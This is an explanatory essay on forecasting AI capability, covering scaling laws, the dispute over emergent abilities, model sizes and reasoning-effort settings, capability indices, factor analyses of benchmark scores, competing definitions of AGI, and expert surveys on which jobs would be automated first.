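Language models learn from text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The same program can train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, so researchers can run a controlled experiment that was never possible with brains or with half a century of chess programs. They keep the design fixed, change one setting and measure how good the model becomes.

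### Size, data and loss

The usual measure is the model's *loss*. For each token in a text, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the right token, and then minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the scaling law that most later work has used:

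loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. DeepMind's researchers trained many models and found that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 best matched the results.

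Suppose a team trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. A billion to the power 0.34 is about 1,148, so the size term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.354. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.536, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58. The model therefore typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2.58, or 7.6 per cent. The table shows the effect of multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten, then by ten again. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row takes a hundred times as many as the one above.

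| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 14.8% |

Each hundredfold increase halves the distance between the loss and its floor of 1.69, where the typical probability would be 18.5 per cent.

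The formula also shows how much a poor split between parameters and tokens raises the loss. If the team spent the computation in the middle row on 100 billion parameters and only 20 billion tokens, the loss would be 2.30, no better than a balanced run with an eighth of the computation. DeepMind had made this kind of mistake with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. The 2022 paper estimated that about 40 billion would have been best for the same amount of computation. Earlier advice had favoured large models and short training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and they recommended stopping while the loss was still about 10 per cent above its final value.

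Researchers still use the 2022 formula. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it only to the best run for each combination of model size and data, because other settings also affect the loss. The formula therefore forecasts the result of a well-tuned run, and a poorly tuned one will do worse. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. The exponents are similar, but the best model for a given amount of compute needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the 2022 paper prescribed, and is correspondingly smaller. Builders of a new kind of machine might therefore find that a similar law holds, but they would need a series of small experiments to find its constants.

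Such forecasts can work for larger runs than the ones they were based on. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), researchers used their scaling law to choose the size and settings of one larger model, then trained it to test the law. The test was modest, because the run took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what a very large model needs.

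### From loss to skill

A team that can forecast a model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.0005, which is too little to show up in a forecast accurate to two decimal places.

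In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from the small ones (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). Performance typically stays no better than random guessing up to a certain model size, then rises well above it. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialised programming tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes similar jumps on logical tasks in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

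Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. Their argument, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right, so small errors compound. If an answer has twenty tokens, raising a model's accuracy on each token from 70 to 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.08 to 1.2, 12, 36 and 82 per cent. The score for whole answers stays near zero and then leaps, although accuracy per token has improved steadily. Many of the jumps disappear when researchers switch to a measure that gives partial credit.

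This is a good reason to doubt that anything sudden happens inside the model, but the jump still matters, because an employer can't use a payroll with only 90 per cent of its digits right. The starting level depends on whether the builders could have seen the skill coming, and the reply suggests they could have. If a small model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, it will probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions, but a tester who lets it try a million times can measure its success rate and track how that rate grows. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Shengding Hu and colleagues on "infinite resolution evaluation", which takes this approach.

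The builders must still know which skill to test. A fine-grained test of payroll won't show them that the next model can find security holes in software. They also need the smaller models for comparison. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical group of people who have only used models large enough to have all these abilities, and so would never know how smaller ones had performed. People outside DeepMind were in much the same position with AlphaZero.

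*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites a review of about a hundred papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously. The paper objects that a collection of abilities is not the same as intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, has many abilities, but engineers built in each one separately.

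General ability may rise gradually even if some skills arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues noted that many abilities improve smoothly with size, that some get worse, and that others never rise above chance in any model. If a job needs a hundred skills and each appears suddenly at a different size, the number of those skills a model has will rise gradually as models grow. General ability would jump only if many skills appeared together, perhaps because they all depended on one missing idea.

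### Small, medium and large

AI companies now sell models at several levels of ability. Anthropic's current family has three main sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Customers pay $0.10 for every million tokens that Haiku 5.5 reads and $0.50 for every million it writes, provided each prompt is shorter than 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Above them is Fable 5.2, which costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

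How much better a more expensive model performs depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Haiku 5.5 scores 39.2 per cent, a figure Aleinikov (2026) takes from Anthropic's table in *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*. The gap is much smaller on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, where Haiku scores 72.4 per cent and Sonnet 83.9. Opus costs twice as much as Sonnet but scores only two points higher on GDPval-AA, a test of real work from many occupations.

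So a company can, within limits, choose a model's level by choosing which sizes to train and sell, but methods matter at least as much as size. The previous Sonnet cost the same as Sonnet 5.5 but scored 10.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below today's Haiku. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts Opus 5.5 on a par with Fable 5.1 on most work at 40 per cent of the price per token, a combination that was not available at any setting a few months earlier.

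Anthropic also released the 5.5 models in order from most to least capable, with Opus on 22 September, Sonnet six days later and Haiku on 7 October. If the first AGI were part of a model family released this way, the public might well get the most capable version first.

### Reasoning effort

A customer can also change the level of a single trained model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five settings, from "low" to "max", which control how many tokens a model uses on a request, including its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic advertises this as a way to "tune cost against intelligence" for each task.

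In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a test he gives every new model. At low effort, the drawing took seven seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort, it took just over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. Every setting above "low" produced a good bicycle frame, so most of the extra money went on other details.

This agrees with Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2. Most of the gain in capability comes by "high", the middle setting, and "max" often adds only a little. More effort can even make the result worse. In *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, Willison (2026) gave that model the same task at maximum effort. It used 128,000 tokens, which cost $1.28, and reached its token limit before it had drawn anything. One setting lower, it drew a good picture for less than six cents.

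Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that giving a model more computation when it is used can improve its results more than adding parameters (work cited in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, 2026). On some problems, the extra computation let a small model beat one 14 times as large. This advantage held where the small model could already solve such problems some of the time. On the hardest problems, using a larger model helped more.

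Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and can recognise a correct solution. With fifty attempts, it succeeds 92 per cent of the time. If it solves a harder problem only once in 100,000 attempts, fifty attempts raise its chance to 0.05 per cent. Reasoning models can also build on earlier steps, but they face a similar limit. More thinking makes a fairly good mathematician more reliable, but does little for someone who has no idea where to begin. Hall raised this doubt about the sped-up machine with an IQ of 100, and the evidence partly supports it.

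The settings also make it hard to say what a model's level is. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 came first in one well-known ranking by spending an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 on each task. A customer who wants an answer in ten seconds gets a lower level of intelligence from the same trained model.

Price is a poor guide to how models compare in level, because a model that costs less per token may need more tokens. The Decoder, a news site, gives the average cost of a task as $2.29 for Sonnet 5 and $1.97 for the larger Opus 4.8, although Sonnet costs less per token. Spending more money also can't make up for a weaker model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns games it has never played. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in a run that cost $25,100,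 while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent for $20,700.

### From one release to the next

According to the overshoot model, how far the first AGI lands above the threshold depends on how much ability increases from one system to the next. A single test is bad at measuring that increase, because older models score zero on a test hard enough for today's models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

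The units mean little in themselves, but Epoch AI offers a comparison: eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best models improved by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, Epoch AI estimates. (It warns that figures for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.)

The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, and that the lead then changed 17 times from February 2024, with a typical leader lasting seven weeks. At 15 points a year, the top score rises about two points in seven weeks, so a typical new leader is ahead of the last one by about a quarter of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

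Some steps have been larger. Rivals took about a year to catch up with GPT-4, which suggests that it was roughly a year's progress, or eight points, ahead of them. Another large step may have come recently. The best model scored 158 in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* (2026). Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists Fable 5.2 at 174 in November and leaves open whether that month's jump was a one-off. Several releases between April and November contributed to the rise, and scores can shift by a few points because Epoch recalculates them all whenever it adds models. Even if all 16 points had come from one release, that would be about a year's progress at the recent rate.

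The index has no mark for a novice or an expert, so comparing these steps with the human range takes some guesswork. Yudkowsky later estimated that AI crossed that range in about five years. At 8 to 15 points a year, the range would be 40 to 75 points wide. A typical new leader would cover 3 to 5 per cent of it, a step like GPT-4's would cover 11 to 20 per cent, and a 16-point step would cover 21 to 40 per cent. These figures are crude, but they would have to be badly wrong for any release so far to have gone from novice to expert in general ability.

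The steps are this small partly because several companies compete. If only one company made models and it released one every six months, each would be seven or eight points better than the last.

One release can cover much more of the range on a single skill. Sonnet's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 10.3 to 70.6 per cent, which looks like the difference between a beginner and a competent worker. Part of this jump again comes from the choice of metric. Epoch AI finds that test scores follow an S-shaped curve as general ability increases, so they rise fastest in the middle. On such a curve, the same improvement in ability would raise a weaker model's score only from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and a stronger model's only from 97 to 99.9. Sonnet was also catching up with larger models that already existed, so the best available score rose by less than Sonnet's did.

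### What the builders can choose

Builders of today's models can choose how capable a model is, but only up to the limit of current methods. They can train a smaller model, and their customers can set it to use less effort. The first AGI will be at that limit when it appears, so its builders could have made something less capable, or perhaps waited, but they could not have started at genius level.

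Adjustable effort also makes it more likely that the first AGI will only just qualify. A model might meet a definition of AGI only when it spends 45 minutes on every task. Testers who raised the effort step by step would then find a first AGI that was slow, expensive and barely good enough.

A model's individual skills are more arbitrary, in the sense of unpredictable, than its overall level. A company that trains another model of a familiar kind can forecast its loss closely and, judging by Epoch's index, would rarely be far wrong about its general ability. The company could still be surprised by what the model can do in programming or law, because a small general improvement can turn failure at a particular job into success. If the first AGI comes from a new method, its builders will be much less able to make these forecasts unless they test the method on a small scale first.

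## What tests of general models show

Epoch's index and the overshoot model both represent ability as a single number. Some philosophers think no single number can describe a machine's ability. If they are right, nobody can say whether the first AGI will start low or high, however much we learn about scaling laws or the human range. General models have now taken enough tests to check part of the philosophers' argument.

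### Minds on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. A system may do well with some goals and environments and badly with others, so anyone who wants a single score has to sort them into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every method of doing this is arbitrary. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, and another that is about as plausible might give it a very different score.

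Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think people are a poor standard for measuring intelligence. People learn languages easily, but they reason badly about abstract propositions and quickly forget what they have learned. A test built around what people do well will favour people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to become very capable without ever being humanlike overall. If they are right, Hall and the defenders of an arbitrary start are both wrong to place the first AGI at a point on a single scale of intelligence.

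A single test therefore shows little about whether a machine has general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

The choice of weights matters only when each of two systems is better than the other at something. If one is at least as good as the other at everything, every sensible weighting ranks it at least as high. A new model often comes close to beating its predecessor at everything, so an index can track progress from model to model quite well. But the starting level is a comparison between machines and people, and each does some things much better than the other, so the choice of weights matters there.

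### Why correlated scores don't settle it

The best reply to the philosophers comes from human testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and that *g* predicts how well they do at work. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

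Models' scores are correlated more strongly than people's. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 entries (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve tests. The tests covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and several kinds of paid work. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. The four tests of paid work did not form a separate group. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variation in its paid-work scores, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81 per cent.

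The scores might correlate because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate in children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that the release date predicts, and the leading factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, this drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from no drop to one of about 33 points. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models and five tests, and the leading dimension's share of all the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So the correlations do not come only from newer models being better, though the correction also removes some real progress.

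Other studies report similar results, but shared data and similar tests limit what they add. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75 per cent of the variation in scores across 156 models. Its scores come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, and it warns that many popular tests measure the same thing. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor that explains 66 per cent. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were so alike.

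Krakauer thinks that models are becoming more specialised. In eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one dimension explained 92 per cent of the variation on four tests. In four later models, it explained only 64 per cent, but four models are far too few to establish a trend. He also subtracted each model's general level from its scores on five tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce this result, because it makes a model's five leftover scores add up to nearly zero, so a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

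The pairs of tests whose scores stayed positively correlated are better evidence. Scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on hard science questions, and scores on school arithmetic problems still correlated with scores on short programming tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also finds that two numbers predict a model's missing scores best, one for general capability and one for a lean towards some subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an earlier analysis whose second dimension was called "Claudiness", because Claude models then tended to be strong at programming and poor at vision and mathematics.

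None of this shows where a machine stands among people. Suppose three models are above the best mathematicians by zero, one and two times the width of the human range, and below the worst housemaid by three, two and one times that width. Their scores at mathematics and housework are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet even the best of the three is far better than any mathematician and worse than any housemaid. Zhu rescales every test to the same average and spread before looking for factors, as researchers normally do, and this removes any information about the human level. The general factor is therefore good evidence that one number can rank models against each other, but it gives no reason to think that any value of that number corresponds to a housemaid or a physicist.

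### The last skill to arrive

If machines acquire different skills at different times, a machine that has just caught up with people at the last skill will be well ahead of them at others. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, uses arithmetic as the obvious example, since any human-level AI built then would have been far better at it than people. AI Impacts (2014) suggests that the machine might seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

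Suppose an AGI needs five skills, and machines improve at each at a steady rate, taking four years to cross the human range. They reach the bottom of that range in year 0 for skill A, year 2 for B, year 4 for C, year 8 for D and year 12 for E. The table shows the level of each skill on a scale where 0 is the bottom of the human range and 1 is the top.

| When the system would count as an AGI | A | B | C | D | E |
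|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4, if three of the five skills are enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Year 5.2, if the average has to reach the range | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Year 8, if four of the five are enough | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Year 12, if it needs all five | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In year 12 the machine is only as good as the least able people at skill E, but at skill A it is above the best people by twice the width of the human range. Its average is also well above that range. In year 4 it would have been within the human range at three skills and below everyone at the other two.

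Every skill in this example improves smoothly. In the overshoot model, small steps put the first AGI just above the threshold, and that is still true here for skill E. The big lead at skill A comes entirely from machines acquiring it earlier than skill E. Smooth progress therefore leads to an AGI like Rosie only if machines acquire the necessary skills at about the same time, or if a system can meet the definition without some of them.

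The machine's lead over the best people at its earliest skill equals the years between the arrival of its earliest and latest skills divided by the years needed to cross the human range, minus one. The lead is measured in widths of that range, so in the example it is 12/4 − 1, or two widths. If all five skills had arrived within four years, the machine would have been at most level with the best people when it qualified. Machines took between three years and about half a century to cross the human range at the skills for which AI Impacts has dates, so the lead could be small or enormous. But calculators overtook people at arithmetic decades ago, and any AGI that can use one will have at least that superhuman skill from the start.

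The example probably exaggerates the lead in some cases. AI companies have a reason to work hardest on whatever stops customers from using their models, which would make the late skills arrive sooner. Some skills also have a ceiling. A careful adult can copy out a telephone number with almost no errors, so no system could be two human-range widths better at it.

A looser definition of artificial general intelligence reduces how far the first one would exceed humans, but may not close the gap. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that a machine should qualify once it could do 95 per cent of the occupations on an official American list. It would have to work as well as the median person in the job, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He still expected it to be vastly superhuman at many or most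 of the other occupations by then. AI Impacts considered requiring only that a machine be competitive with a person overall, with some superhuman talents and some skills missing, but found this hard to define. For example, if the test is what a company will pay, a microscope might already be superhuman.

### Where the definitions put the threshold

The published definitions correspond roughly to different rows of the table. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the paper places the ChatGPT of 2023 in this group. By that standard, the first AGI has already arrived, at a low level. A "competent" AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which no public system did at the time. The comparison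 is only with people who have the skill, so a system's written English must match that of fluent, literate adults. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems must reach the 90th and 99th percentiles.

A system qualifies for a level on the scale by reaching it on most tasks, so it can qualify despite serious gaps. Morris and colleagues point out that it can also be superhuman at some tasks when it qualifies. As Scientific American noted, they do not list the tasks or give the number that separates a narrow system from a general one, so two testers could place the same model at different levels.

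In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a much higher standard, requiring an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its abilities. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a widely used theory in psychology, and test them with tasks adapted from those psychologists give people. Each ability is worth a tenth of the total, and they count only a system with full marks as an AGI. The table gives their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with each ability marked out of ten.

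| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

These figures support both sides of the dispute over whether minds can be ranked on a single scale. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it would not rank lower under any choice of weights. But how close it comes to a person depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 91 if knowledge, literacy and mathematics made up 90 per cent of the total, and 46 if they made up 10 per cent. It would score zero if the scores were multiplied together, because strength in one ability could not then make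 up for a complete lack of another.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that the total can be misleading. They say a machine that scored 90 per cent but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia. People do the marking, so different markers may reach different totals. The example questions also assume an English speaker.

Full marks also require more than an ordinary education, since probably few graduates could master everything on the list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to check in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a sequel to the Levels of AGI. They would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and the result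 would be the percentage of people the system beats at each.

Burnell and colleagues discuss the profile of a system above the median on all ten faculties, which they say can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed the usual bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, fairly typical for mental tests, one in eleven would be. A machine that only just met this standard would therefore have fewer weak points than ten people in eleven, all of whom have general intelligence by any normal use of the words. So far Burnell and colleagues have published only profiles of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are still missing for learning, attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

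At the other extreme, the research firm Forrester declares in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI came in 2026, because OpenAI's Astra meets the lowest of the firm's four stages, which requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. This standard is even lower than Hall's, because a good housemaid does not need close supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models in the 2025 study do not meet the stricter definition, because it requires parity across the whole profile.

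### Genius, clerk or neither

GPT-5's successors are well ahead of it on Epoch's index, so its scores are probably a lower bound for what the best models can do now. The scores still show that its profile of abilities is a poor match for any one kind of person.

AI shows something like genius most clearly in mathematics. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the best models' mathematical ability as "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics. Their scale covers only arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a good student and a system that can win the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AI now has, would both get ten out of ten. The scale measures how far a machine falls short of an educated adult, but not how far it exceeds one. GPT-5 also gets the single point available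 for reading speed, and could not score higher by reading faster.

Some other results look closer to the level of a competent clerk. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and two out of three for its own voice, but none for rhythm or musical judgement. Its hearing would be good enough for a receptionist's job. Sonnet 5.5's score on OSWorld suggests that newer models can also operate ordinary office software fairly reliably.

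GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the kind a new maid forms when she learns on her first morning where the cups go and still knows it the next week. Forrester reports a similar weakness in the models of 2026, which do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared understanding as a colleague would.

Engineers work around this by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each task, or a set of notes to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think these hide the weakness without fixing it, and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.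 An employer would side with them, since employers care whether the work gets done. But under this approach, the same trained model could go from below the AGI threshold to above it because somebody wrote better software for storing and finding its notes.

Long tasks test several abilities together. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the best models much more precise, but they remain rough. If a model tries each of 31 tasks once and succeeds at about half of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent. With 14 tasks, the range would be about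 24 to 76 per cent.

A long horizon also does not necessarily mean that an AI works at the level of an employee. Someone who finishes each day's work correctly half the time has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure. Redwood Research likewise expected AI to manage far shorter programming jobs at 90 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent. Such a system may be less dependable than a clerk at a morning's filing, even if it can do things no clerk could attempt.

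Definitions of artificial general intelligence now rarely require physical work like Rosie's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In 2024 the magazine was still joking about how hard it was to get most robots to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Morris and colleagues count physical skill as a bonus, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Tyler objected to Hall on the same grounds in 2009.

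Wozniak's coffee test and a version by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which asks a robot to work as a competent cook in any kitchen, are the main tests that remain. Their value depends on the kitchen being unfamiliar, because a robot that has practised in one house may be repeating a routine. Only success in many unfamiliar houses would show that it can adapt to a new one as a person does, and even that would show only that it can do housework. Marcus listed the kitchen task with others, including writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form, and he did not treat any one of them as enough.

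Leaving housework out of the definition lowers the level at which the first AGI starts. If skill E in the worked example is housework, the first AGI arrives in year 8 under a definition without it, instead of year 12. The machine's best skill is then one width above the human range instead of two, and it is still one width below the worst housemaid at making a bed.

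## Which jobs were expected to go first, and which did

Hall expected nearly the opposite of an AGI that has every mental skill it needs but can't make a bed. He predicted that machines would master the work of secretaries and truck drivers first because, if general intelligence starts low and climbs slowly, they should master routine service work years before research. Several surveys have asked AI researchers when machines would master different kinds of work. Some of the dates the researchers gave have now passed, so we can begin to compare the order they expected with what happened.

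### A child, a conversation and a Nobel prize

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the views of 21 people at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on AGI. Eleven worked or studied in universities, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. The survey questions were about when AI would solve problems as well as a third grader (aged eight or nine), pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass human level.

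*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. They disagreed strongly about the order of the others, which might be expected to follow the stages of a mind growing up.

One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing as a person must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought the two needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required the machine to fake irrationality and emotion. Both answers imply that an ordinary person is harder to build than a scientist, which reverses Hall's order. A third thought the child's level might come first, but only because better language processing could let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

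The counts are too close to show a majority view. According to a blog post about the survey, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), its chart shows that 42 per cent (nine people) expected AI to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 38 per cent (eight people) expected it to reach the third-grader milestone in that period. The second figure excludes anyone who expected the third-grader milestone within ten years, so the figures don't show that the group expected the Turing test first. destinyland, in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, counts seven people who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years.

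AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2040 as the median date for an even chance of passing the Turing test. It warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic, and that they may have had different tests in mind. (When respondents asked, the organisers suggested a conversation of an hour, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery.)

The remark about the third-grade exam has held up best. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for literacy and mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which eight-year-olds can do. The Nobel milestone is harder to judge. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 chemistry prize for their work on it, but AlphaFold is a narrow system and did not receive the prize itself.

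### What machine-learning researchers expected

A much larger series of surveys covered particular jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. An occupation counted as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, and the others gave the chance of it happening within certain numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

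The respondents' order was close to Hall's. They expected machines to take over truck driving in 2027, retail sales in 2031 and surgery in 2053. Machines would routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove, in about 2059. Respondents put their own job, AI research, last. Those who took their first degree in Europe expected it to go in 2096, those from Asia in 2125 and those from North America in 2140. All three groups had the same order, except that the Asian group expected truck driving and retail sales to go at almost the same time.

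Machine-learning researchers may know little about robots, and most of these jobs need some sort of body. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed a broader group that included roboticists. According to Grace and colleagues, Walsh's roboticists gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2065 and his AI experts by 2061, compared with 2057 for their own respondents. The similar dates are reassuring about the overall timing, but they don't test the order in which the jobs would be automated.

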